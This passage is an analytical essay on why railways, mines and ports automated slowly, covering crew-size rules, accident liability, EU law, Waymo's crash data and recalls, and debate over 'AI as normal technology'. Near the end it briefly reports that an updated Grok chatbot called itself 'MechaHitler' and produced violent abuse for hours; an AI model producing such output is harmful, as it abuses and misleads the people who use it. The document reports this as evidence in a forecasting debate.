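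Striking down the rule would not necessarily have freed railroads from crew minimums. The agency expects its rule to override state laws on crew size, so without it states could set their own. In 2019, when it had no crew rule, the agency tried to block such laws, but another appeals court overturned that decision in 2021.

As of late 2026 the rule is in force. The Trump administration has defended it, and BLET, a union of locomotive engineers, praised that defense. Congress may also write a two-person minimum into law, which a later administration could not repeal by itself. In May a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add this minimum to a large transport bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026).

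In July, Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs a Senate committee responsible for the bill, was leaning against attaching the rail measure to any temporary extension of the existing law (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). Around the start of September, Congress passed an extension that gave it until December 11 to agree on a long-term bill (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*).

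### Who pays when there is no driver

When a driver passes a red signal and a passenger is hurt, the passenger usually claims against the railway, because employers are liable for mistakes their employees make at work. The operating company therefore already pays for most of the driver's mistakes, though Dunietz warned in Undark that removing the driver could leave it to "shoulder the blame". Automation has more effect on what the injured person has to prove and which other companies might have to pay.

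Removing the driver changes the argument over liability, which is often about what one person did in a few seconds, into one about decisions that several companies made over years. The operator may have maintained the track badly or trained its controllers poorly. The manufacturer may have supplied a faulty brake, or the software company may have supplied a program that misidentified a person as a shadow.

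The collision at the Jimblebar mine, where an intersection existed in the control system but not on the road, shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. The mine maintained the map and marked the roads, but the supplier could have designed the software to warn staff when the map did not match the roads. Companies usually settle such questions in advance by contract, with one agreeing to cover the other's losses. A large manufacturer can make that promise credibly, but a small software company may not have enough money to keep it.

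Software also links accidents that used to be separate. Suppose a company has 100 trucks with drivers, and each truck has a 1% chance a year of an accident that costs $1 million. The company can expect to pay $1 million a year, and will have five or more accidents in fewer than 1% of years. Now suppose the trucks drive themselves, and their only accident risk is a 1 in 200 chance each year that a software defect causes an accident on every truck. The expected cost falls to $500,000 a year, but the company owes $100 million in a year when the defect causes those accidents. An insurer would charge extra to cover that risk, and a company without enough insurance could go bankrupt.

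The company would stop its trucks after the first accident or two, so the number of claims depends on how quickly it finds the common cause. Rio Tinto, for example, suspended its override command after the train collision of May 2024. The supplier is more exposed to accidents with a shared cause than any one customer, because every site that uses its software may have the same defect.

A staffed railway can also face ruinous claims. The company whose train destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic had C$25 million of liability insurance and filed for bankruptcy the month after the disaster.

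### When fewer accidents save nothing

An operator's expected yearly cost from accidents is the number of claims multiplied by the average award. Automation may reduce the number of claims but raise the average award, because jurors may be harsher on a company that chose a flawed design than on a driver who made a slip. If a metro line had four serious claims a year with drivers and one without, automation would lower its expected cost as long as the average award rose to less than four times its previous level.

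| | Claims a year | Average award | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With drivers | 4 | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Automated, awards double | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Automated, awards quadruple | 1 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Automated, awards six times as large | 1 | $3 million | $3 million |

The operator gains nothing from its better safety record when awards have risen by the same factor as claims have fallen:

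New award ÷ old award = old number of claims ÷ new number of claims

On the metro line, compensation awards would have to be four times as large to cancel the operator's savings from fewer injuries. A smaller increase is enough when the safety gain is smaller. At the Western Australian mine where driverless trucks had 11% fewer incidents than trucks with drivers, awards only 12% larger would have cancelled the savings. At the metro line's break-even point, three fewer people a year would still be seriously hurt, but the operator would save nothing on compensation.

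Labour savings raise the break-even award. If the line has 20 trains and saves $300,000 a year on each, as in the earlier metro example, it saves $6 million a year. The average award would then have to reach $8 million, 16 times the old figure, before accident costs cancelled the whole gain. But if the new equipment costs $6 million a year, the break-even award is $2 million again. Larger awards are therefore most likely to stop projects that would barely make money anyway. This example depends on invented award sizes, and railways have had too few accidents without staff aboard to show whether juries award more.

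### Why a mine has it easier

At a mine, one company controls the site and employs nearly everyone on it, directly or through contractors, so it can train them and control where they go. A metro operator has to deal with children, tourists and drunk passengers, whom it cannot train or choose.

Compensation is simpler for a mine too. In many countries, an injured employee receives fixed payments from a workers' compensation scheme without proving fault, and in return has a limited right to sue the employer. The employee or a contractor may still sue the truck's manufacturer, but there are fewer possible claimants, and the mine knows who they are. The mine's largest loss after a serious accident may be lost production while the regulator investigates.

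Safety approval is also simpler for a mine, because its safety plan covers only its own site. A railway has to satisfy a regulator that the public is safe on its platforms and crossings. Rio Tinto's ore railway is between the two, because it has a single owner but also has public crossings. Like mines, container terminals keep the public out, but truck drivers employed by other companies enter every day.

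### Two European laws

The European Union is changing its rules on liability for harm and on what companies must do to prevent it. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. As under the 1985 directive it replaces, manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. The new directive explicitly defines software as a product, including AI and software that runs on a remote server.

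A passenger injured by a platform door could claim against both the company that built the door and the company that wrote its software. Courts can order the companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability, which could apply to a firm that fits driverless kits to old trucks.

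The directive covers trains, metro control systems, port cranes and mine trucks sold in the EU. But only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, lost data or damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. A port with a broken crane, or a shipping line whose ship leaves late, has to rely on its contracts. Older equipment stays under the old law, though a substantial software update may make it count as a new product.

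The AI Act of 2024 works more like safety approval. Suppliers of "high-risk" AI must manage its risks, test it, keep records and make human oversight possible. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses in infrastructure covers safety components for road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not railways, ports or mines. Main-line trains come under EU railway law, and the Act only requires future railway rules to take its high-risk requirements into account. The 2024 text also covered AI that performs safety functions in some machinery. This could include port cranes and driverless vehicles that use machine learning to detect people, though some of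 those duties may move to machinery law.

Much existing automation is probably outside the Act, because the Act does not define AI to include software that only follows rules written by people. Conventional metro control systems mostly work that way. A camera system trained to recognize people on the track would count as AI. Neither law can explain why driverless trains have spread slowly so far, because both come decades after the first ones.

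### Has liability stopped a project?

Liability did not cause any of the cancellations or delays described so far. TfL's analysts rejected conversion because of cost, and software problems delayed Rio Tinto's railway. Rio Tinto kept running driverless trains after several derailments, and the operators of more than 2,000 km of GoA4 metro have all accepted the risk in some form.

Dunietz's Undark article lists liability among the biggest obstacles to driverless trains but gives no example of a railway that abandoned them because of it. Dunietz quotes Dale Lewis, a former director of strategic analysis at the freight railroad CSX, who gave other reasons for keeping crews. Lewis said that seven two-person crews can move up to 300 truckloads across the United States, so removing them saves little, and that a railroad would have to negotiate with each union.

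The railroads that challenged the crew-size rule sought more freedom to run trains with one person, so they were evidently willing to accept whatever liability came with it. This is weaker evidence about trains with nobody aboard, because a one-person crew still leaves someone at the controls.

Unattended trains hurt so few people that insurers have little to base a price on, whereas robotaxis drive enough miles for insurers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. If an insurer refused to cover a driverless line, or a tender collapsed because no supplier would accept the risk, that would be good evidence that liability stops projects. Such cases could go unreported, because an owner who drops an idea after talking to an insurer has no reason to announce it.

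## Why robotaxis spread while main-line trains kept their drivers

City streets are technically harder to automate than railways, because pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can appear from any side. Yet robotaxis have spread while main-line trains have kept their drivers, so technical difficulty alone doesn't decide where automation spreads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, ran about 300 robotaxis in San Francisco in 2024, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week in cities across the United States, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

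Robotaxi use has grown quickly but is still a tiny share of traffic. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver by the end of 2024 and about 220 million more in the next 18 months. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total is less than 0.01% of one year's traffic. By comparison, unattended trains run on 11% of the world's metro length. Robotaxis were also slow to reach the public. Google started the project in 2009, and the public service opened in Phoenix in 2020.

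### How the safety figures were made

By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, so its rate is fairly easy to work out. For the human rate, Waymo's researchers used police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most. Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the human rate to account for the missing ones. The adjustment widens the gap, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

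Most of the remaining risk seems to come from other drivers. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. A self-driving car can avoid hitting the car ahead but can do little about a driver who is about to hit it from behind.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They found 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The driverless rate was 68% lower, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

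The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because no other robotaxi company publishes it, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes had nobody inside, which reduces injuries even if the driving is no better. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi could have a lower rate and still drive worse than a careful person.

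The gap in injury crashes between Waymo's cars and human drivers depends heavily on which human drivers the researchers choose. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than humans by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by the IIHS's. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 between the two. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts its cars serve and the IIHS used the whole urban area.

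Neither comparison provides much evidence about deaths. Human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the absence of any in the IIHS data could easily be luck.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

Both studies also leave out freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo started freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 because of how its cars behaved in construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, gives two possible causes. The software could fail to recognize a construction zone, or it could drive into one because it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

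The problem came back after freeway rides resumed. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, according to Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). The company updated its software on November 6, but on November 9 three cars drove into lanes that workers had marked off with cones. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a car used the shoulder on November 10 to try to pass police who were holding back traffic.

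On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an imminent hazard to public safety. The company then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), so most of its service continued.

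On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerns closed lanes, and the remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The other concerns cars that don't stay stopped when a police officer directs traffic by hand, and Waymo had no fix for it at the end of the month. Earlier recalls dealt with cars that passed stopped school buses (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) and cars that slowed for flooded lanes without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

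These failures resemble the exceptions that keep drivers in trains. A person understands a line of cones or a police officer's raised hand without special training, and Waymo's software still gets them wrong after hundreds of millions of miles. But the company could withdraw from the roads where its software failed and keep selling rides on the others. A railway whose trains can't handle one curve or crossing has no other way to reach the next station.

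Remote staff help robotaxis with some unusual situations. Waymo's remote staff advise the software but don't steer, though Teoh and colleagues note that federal crash data don't distinguish this remote assistance from remote driving. Robotaxis also need less on-site help than trains, because a passenger in a stalled robotaxi can usually open the door and walk away.

### A taxi and a freight train

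The table compares a robotaxi with a freight train. The fare, the taxi driver's pay, and the robotaxi's price and lifespan are assumed round numbers. The train figures come from the earlier examples and Rio Tinto's ore railway. The 25 mph figure assumes a one-second reaction time and firm braking.

| | Robotaxi | Freight train |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of driving | $10 of a $20 fare | 20 cents on a tonne of ore that earns $30 |
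| Price and life | $150,000 for the car, kept for 5 years | $16.5 million to automate a train, with a 30-year life |
| Who automates | A new company that owns its whole fleet | The railway that already employs the crews |
| Distance to stop | About 70 feet from 25 mph, 300 feet at highway speed | More than a mile from 55 mph |

Half a million rides a week across 4,488 cars is about 111 rides per car, or 16 a day. If a human driver earns $20 an hour and completes two rides an hour, replacing that driver saves about $58,000 per car a year. Over five years at a discount rate of 8%, the saving has a present value of about $231,000. That is nearly twice the $120,000 that automation adds to the price of the car, if an ordinary taxi costs $30,000.

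Trains failed the same test, because removing the crew was worth less than half of what Rio Tinto spent. The robotaxi would still be worth the cost if remote staff, cleaning and charging came to as much as about $28,000 per car a year.

Waymo could also put new cars on public roads without converting anything already there, and taxi owners could keep their existing cars until they wore out. A company that wanted to run driverless trains on somebody else's line would need the line's owner to install the signals and give it track time.

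Drivers also have less bargaining power against a new entrant like Waymo. Taxi drivers can lobby against it, and the Teamsters union has opposed local permits for autonomous vehicles, but they can't stop Waymo's service by striking, because Waymo doesn't employ them. New York's subway operators, by contrast, work for the agency that would have to replace them.

Short stopping distances also reduce the range that sensors need. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that the IIHS researchers counted happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less. If a sensor detects a person 50 metres away, a car travelling at 25 mph has more than twice the distance it needs to stop. The Dutch test train needed the full 50 metres to stop from 34 km/h (about 21 mph).

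### The case that investors paid for it

The calculation for the robotaxi leaves out the cost of developing the software, which may be the largest cost. Robotaxis could have spread simply because investors were willing to lose billions on them, in which case their growth is little evidence of whether they are profitable.

Alphabet reported Waymo's 2024 results within "Other Bets", a group of young businesses that together lost about $4.4 billion. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service in December 2024. At half a million rides a week, Waymo gives about 26 million rides a year, so every $1 billion of yearly development cost comes to about $38 a ride, nearly twice the assumed fare. At ten times as many rides, it would come to $3.80 a ride, which is still most of the $4.80 left after paying for the car in the earlier example.

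Without Waymo's own accounts, outsiders can't tell how close the company is to that point. But investors' money can't be the whole explanation, since Cruise had plenty and failed. The investment also results partly from the other differences between robotaxis and trains. A company that teaches software to drive in Phoenix can reuse most of that software in Miami, so investors are paying for a chance at a very large market. The savings from automating one railway mostly stay on that railway, so its owner has much less reason to accept a decade of losses.

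### Highway trucks

Driverless highway trucks help separate labour cost from the other explanations, because removing the driver should save more than it does in a taxi. A truck crossing the United States covers about 2,800 miles, or 51 hours at 55 mph. Federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours of driving per shift, so the trip takes five shifts. Moving the 300 truckloads one freight train can carry would therefore take about 1,500 driver shifts by road. The train would need seven two-person crews, according to the former railroad director Dale Lewis. A driverless truck could also finish the trip in just over two days plus fuel stops.

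Driverless trucks have spread more slowly than robotaxis. The American company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with a single truck. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer. California only recently authorized driverless heavy trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Truck companies don't publish mileage as Waymo does, so nobody can compare their crash rates with human truckers' in the same way.

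The most likely reason robotaxis have spread faster than driverless trucks is that Waymo can avoid freeways and keep most of its customers, while a long-distance truck company has to use them and can't avoid the closed lanes and police roadblocks that its software handles worst. A loaded truck also needs roughly 500 feet to stop at highway speed, much further than a car. This suggests that a large labour saving isn't enough to make automation spread when a company can't choose easy roads.

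Trucks may be a few years behind, though. Waymo had run a public service for four years by the time it had 300 cars in San Francisco, and Aurora started driverless deliveries only in 2025.

### What the comparison says about each cause

Residual tasks matter less in a taxi because passengers can look after themselves when it stops. These tasks still exist, as is clear from the recalls, but Waymo has avoided many of them by choosing where to drive. Similarly, Rio Tinto could control most of what happened around the trains on its railway.

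Labour savings also favour taxis over trains, but trucks show that these savings can't explain everything. Replacement cycles clearly slowed the automation of old metros, but they had little to do with Waymo's growth, because its cars didn't have to replace an existing fleet. Safe performance seems to have been necessary, since Waymo is unlikely to have kept its permits if its cars had crashed more often than human drivers.

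Safety approval has slowed robotaxis but not stopped them. California grants permission area by area, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* shows that the state's Public Utilities Commission must also approve the company's passenger safety plan when the area grows. Regulators can therefore let a service start small and withdraw part of their permission, as they did with freeways.

The public has been less tolerant of robotaxi companies than of railways. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to shut down the programmes responsible. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The head of a highway safety association complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human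 drivers cause. But Waymo has still grown, so that attitude can't be decisive everywhere.

These three cases can't show how much each cause contributes, because taxis differ from main-line trains in labour cost, vehicle life, ownership, unions and stopping distance, and each of these differences fits the result. Almost all the robotaxi evidence here also comes from one company, whose success may be partly due to good engineering or luck that another company wouldn't have.

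City buses would be a better test. California's new rules also authorize driverless public transport, and a bus uses the same streets as a robotaxi at similar speeds. But most American buses belong to public agencies with few competitors, unionized drivers and federal grants that protect their jobs. If robotaxis become common in a city where buses keep their drivers, ownership and bargaining power would look more important than the difficulty of driving. Some of the gap would still come from the bus itself, because standing passengers can fall when it brakes hard and wheelchair users may need help to board.

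## The argument from slow automation to slow AI, premise by premise

Some people who forecast the effects of AI look at the slow automation of railways, mines and ports and conclude that AI will take decades to enter physical infrastructure. Their argument has five premises:

1. Trains, mine trucks and port cranes were technically easy to automate.
2. Their owners still automated them slowly.
3. The reasons for the delay were economic and institutional.
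4. The same reasons will apply to AI in physical infrastructure.
5. AI will not remove them.

People who argue from railways that AI will spread slowly usually blame slow automation on weak competition, staff resistance, and laws that protect jobs or hold machines to a higher standard than people. They infer that most drivers would keep driving for years even if AI were free and nearly perfect.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The conclusion could still be right for some other reason, and the premises may hold for one industry but not another.

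### The "normal technology" thesis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the general theory behind this argument in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, though they take their examples mostly from electricity, medicine and self-driving cars. They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread in four steps, as electricity and the internet did, not that it is unimportant.

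Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is a person's or company's decision to use one. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to companies, customs and laws. For a metro, the invention might be a way of recognizing objects in camera images, and the innovation might be a system that detects people on the track. A city adopts the system by ordering it. Diffusion happens as other cities follow and rewrite their staffing agreements and safety rules. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so faster invention need not produce faster diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take "decades, not years".

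Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". Part of their evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to forecast what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because developers struggle to anticipate how a more complex model will behave outside the tests.

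The paper's example is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. The tool therefore looked accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. This is good evidence that testing can mislead, but weaker evidence of slow diffusion, because hospitals used the tool anyway. Agencies may also have kept simple methods because complex ones predicted people's behaviour no better.

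Self-driving cars fit the thesis better. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, and the data from those drives improves the software. The game-playing program AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself. Cars needed more than two decades because developers could not safely expand their tests much at each step. Driverless trains face the same limit, since letting a passenger train learn from collisions would endanger people.

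### Electric motors in factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shafts instead of in the order that suited the work. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved them little.

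The large gains from electricity came once machines had their own motors and owners could lay out the whole factory around a production line. Owners also had to hire and train workers differently, and they learned how by experiment. Thomas Edison's first central power station opened in New York in 1882, but electricity made little difference to productivity statistics until about 1920.

The owner of an old metro line, like the owner of a steam-age factory, gets the main benefit of new technology only after rebuilding most of it. But the 40 years electricity took to change the whole economy include the time needed to build power stations and string wires. An owner building a new factory in 1910 could give each machine a motor from the start, just as a city can open a new metro line without drivers. The history of electricity supports the idea that old layouts cause delay, but we can't use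 it to estimate how many years AI will take.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that AI may not belong in the same class as electricity, because earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, whereas AI imitates thinking and may soon do physical work too. For a railway, this difference matters less than whether the AI needs a rebuilt line. If even a very clever program can only control trains with new brakes and signals, it can't run them until the railway installs that equipment, just as the electric motor had to wait for new factories.

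### Easy to drive, harder to run

Steering, starting and stopping a vehicle on a closed route was easy enough to automate. Rio Tinto's ore trains had covered almost 3 million miles automatically by the end of 2018 (Fortune, 2019), and unattended metros had already been running for decades.

Open main lines have always been hard to automate because of long stopping distances, public crossings and breakdowns far from help. The German research organization Fraunhofer says that even perceiving a self-driving train's surroundings requires more research. If the technology wasn't ready, the fact that main lines still have drivers is poor evidence that railways are slow to adopt technology that is ready.

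This objection weakens the case for slow AI, because better AI might remove technical obstacles. AI could learn to recognize a person on the track in the rain, or to diagnose a fault from a vibration. But it can't shorten a train's stopping distance, so main lines would still need lower speeds or new equipment beside the track.

Ports and mines fall between metros and main lines, because their driverless machines have worked for years but have not always kept up with skilled operators. Metros are therefore the only case where the technology was clearly ready decades ago and most owners still chose drivers. The premise would also hold for main lines if one railway ran ordinary freight unattended among other traffic for several years and similar railways still kept their crews.

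### Choosing the cases that stalled

People who argue from railways and ports also picked these cases because they had stalled, which makes automation look slower than it is. Suppose engineers have learned to run 20 kinds of machine without an operator, and the automated versions of twelve spread within ten years while the other eight took forty. The twelve seem unremarkable now, so people will write about the eight. Readers will conclude that automation takes forty years, although it took ten or less for most of the machines.

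The choice of cases affects the conclusion even within the same industries. China's fleet of driverless mine trucks almost quadrupled in a year, and automated gates are now standard at large container ports. Someone who looked only at those two cases would conclude that automation is fast.

Yet the Chinese trucks don't simply refute the premise, because manufacturers had begun testing driverless trucks in the early 1990s. The technology took three decades from those tests to become common anywhere, but only a year or two once suppliers could offer Chinese mines a cheap truck that kept up with a human driver. A forecast for AI depends on whether its products have reached that stage. A port that can already buy crane software that works as fast as its operators may be near the end of the wait, while a railway that hopes for a robot conductor is at the beginning.

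A fairer test would list every kind of operator's job that a commercial system can do, before looking at how quickly each system spread. Researchers would then count the years from each system's first commercial sale until half of new buyers chose the automated version. If the typical result were 30 years, the premise would be well supported. If it were ten, railways would be an exception that needed its own explanation.

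Critics can also choose comparisons that suit their case. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with the personal computer and prefers social media, search engines and smartphones, which took years rather than decades to take off. But a driver can't automate a metro line the way a person can start using a smartphone, without asking anyone.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns against treating access as use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after its "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Those figures are now old, but the distinction between access and use still matters for counts of "autonomous-ready" mine trucks.

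### Obstacles that better technology would remove

How well economic and institutional causes explain the delays also depends on the industry. They fit metros best, since cost stopped conversion in London, and a union contract and state politics preserved two-person crews in New York. In ports, the equipment itself was part of the problem, and better software could help it cope with exceptions.

Economic and institutional obstacles also respond differently to technical progress. Economic obstacles shrink as equipment gets cheaper. Cheaper trucks, for example, helped driverless haulage spread in China, and if AI halved the price of a retrofit kit, many mines that now find it a poor investment would buy it. An institutional obstacle, such as a staffing clause or a rule requiring two people on a train, stays in place until people agree to change it.

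The guide offers air traffic control as a good example of bottlenecks in American public institutions. It still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it. Like a metro, it is a safety-critical service with no competitor. A shortage of clever software cannot explain the delay, because even ordinary modern equipment has not been installed.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of this. It argues that slow institutions are evidence about institutions, not about AI, which could still change human life more than any earlier technology. This objection is to the word "normal" and doesn't weaken the forecast about trains and ports. The paper says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable by 2035.

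Evidence from ports could settle more of the question. If owners start buying automated cranes once the cranes match skilled operators on ordinary cargo, the earlier delay was mostly technical. If they still don't buy them, they must have some other reason, such as a contract or too little traffic.

### How AI differs from earlier automation

Engineers build traditional metro automation by writing rules for one task, and the system needs trains, signals and platforms that suit those rules. Newer AI learns from examples, and a company can copy the trained system to thousands of machines. Waymo used this advantage to spread its cars through cities without any new roads. Depending on the use, AI in infrastructure would face anywhere from a few of the old obstacles to nearly all of them.

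| Use of AI | New equipment | Safety approval | Existing jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that plans repairs or yard moves | Little | Usually none | Planners and clerks |
| Driving software on an existing vehicle | Sensors and controls | Needed | Drivers |
| A general-purpose robot at the existing controls | The robot | Needed, with little precedent | Drivers and perhaps maintenance staff |
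| A new line or terminal without drivers | Everything | Needed | Few, because nobody works there yet |

Planning software will probably spread fastest, as automated gates did in ports. High-risk industries often adopt AI quickly for low-risk tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that most American doctors in one survey used AI, but those uses included transcribing notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. A railway could similarly use AI in every office and still have drivers in its trains.

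A robot that could use a train's existing levers would avoid much of the cost of a conversion because it would need no new signals. But software wired directly to a train's controls can drive it more cheaply than a robot that pulls levers. The robot would be more valuable outside the cab. If it could climb down, walk along a broken ore train and apply the handbrakes, it would do a task that is still left to people and that cameras can't do.

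Other jobs have similar tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on American truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles twice a day, secure loads, keep food cold, make repairs and deal with customers and paperwork. Levy expects automation to reach these tasks much later than highway driving.

The blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that such tasks give people little protection, because a company can pay enough workers to record themselves doing a job and then train AI on the recordings, and because investors are putting large sums into robotics. In theahura's view, the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything people do.

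Recordings should work well for coupling wagons or checking brakes, which staff do every day. They should work worst for rare emergencies, such as evacuating a train in a smoke-filled tunnel. A metro may go years without such an evacuation, and each one is different. Developers could record drills or simulate an evacuation, but a regulator would have to decide whether a drill with calm volunteers is good enough evidence. A manufacturer also has to build, charge and repair the robots, and the operator's staff will want to bargain over them. So a capable robot would remove much of the cost of conversion, but the operator would still need safety approval and the staff's consent.

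Even very capable AI may be difficult to approve if it is unreliable. In the talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) distinguishes two ways an AI agent could complete 70% of its tasks. It might always succeed on the same 70%, in which case a company can use it for those and give the rest to people. Or it might fail at random on any task 30% of the time, which would make it useless for driving a train. Benchmarks usually give both the same score.

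The team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that an AI agent could for now have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated, and being trusted where mistakes have serious consequences. A metro control system is automated and trusted, but it can do only one job. A general-purpose robot driver would need all three. Companies have released stronger models since that talk, so the gap between accuracy and reliability could be smaller now. Repeating the test with newer models would be the most direct way to find out.

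The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, disputes the claim that safety worries slow AI down. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites an untested update that the social network X made to its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. The group asks how this fits a world in which fear of small errors delays technology for decades.

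The example is good evidence that some companies won't hold back out of caution alone. But X could update a chatbot without anyone's permission, while a metro needs a regulator's approval to run trains without staff. Slow diffusion in dangerous uses therefore depends on enforced rules. AI could spread quickly and carelessly through parts of infrastructure that regulators don't check, such as software that ranks bridges for inspection.

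### Whether AI could remove the obstacles

Even if AI faces the same obstacles as earlier automation, it might help remove them. It could write control software, simulate thousands of emergencies and draft safety evidence, which would make conversions cheaper. For example, AI could probably now do much of the programming that the Dutch railway NS had to do for its trial.

How much time this saves depends on how much of the project is software. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI speeds up only the execution, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly, the whole job would still take two-thirds as long. In a metro conversion, the share AI could speed up is probably smaller,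 because crews have to raise platforms and install doors in the few hours each night when no trains run.

Software engineering is a useful test because few regulations protect its workers. Narayanan and Kapoor found no mass layoffs caused by AI there, and say the companies that blamed AI for job cuts were under financial pressure. But according to the critique *AI is Not Normal Technology*, AI wrote about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In a 2026 Substack note, Narayanan agrees that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but says they release software only moderately faster.

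Both sides can be right, because AI can spread through an occupation without removing the people in it. Narayanan himself says programmers adopted coding agents unusually quickly. London's Victoria line is an older example, with drivers aboard its automatic trains. A forecast that AI will take decades to replace infrastructure staff is therefore much safer than a forecast that infrastructure operators will take decades to use it.

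Regulators might work faster with AI too, because much of the approval process consists of preparing and reading documents. Other delays, such as public comment periods, the East and Gulf Coast dockworkers' ban on fully automated equipment and promises not to dismiss drivers, don't depend on the amount of work. People can shorten these delays by changing the rules or paying for consent, but not by adding computing power.

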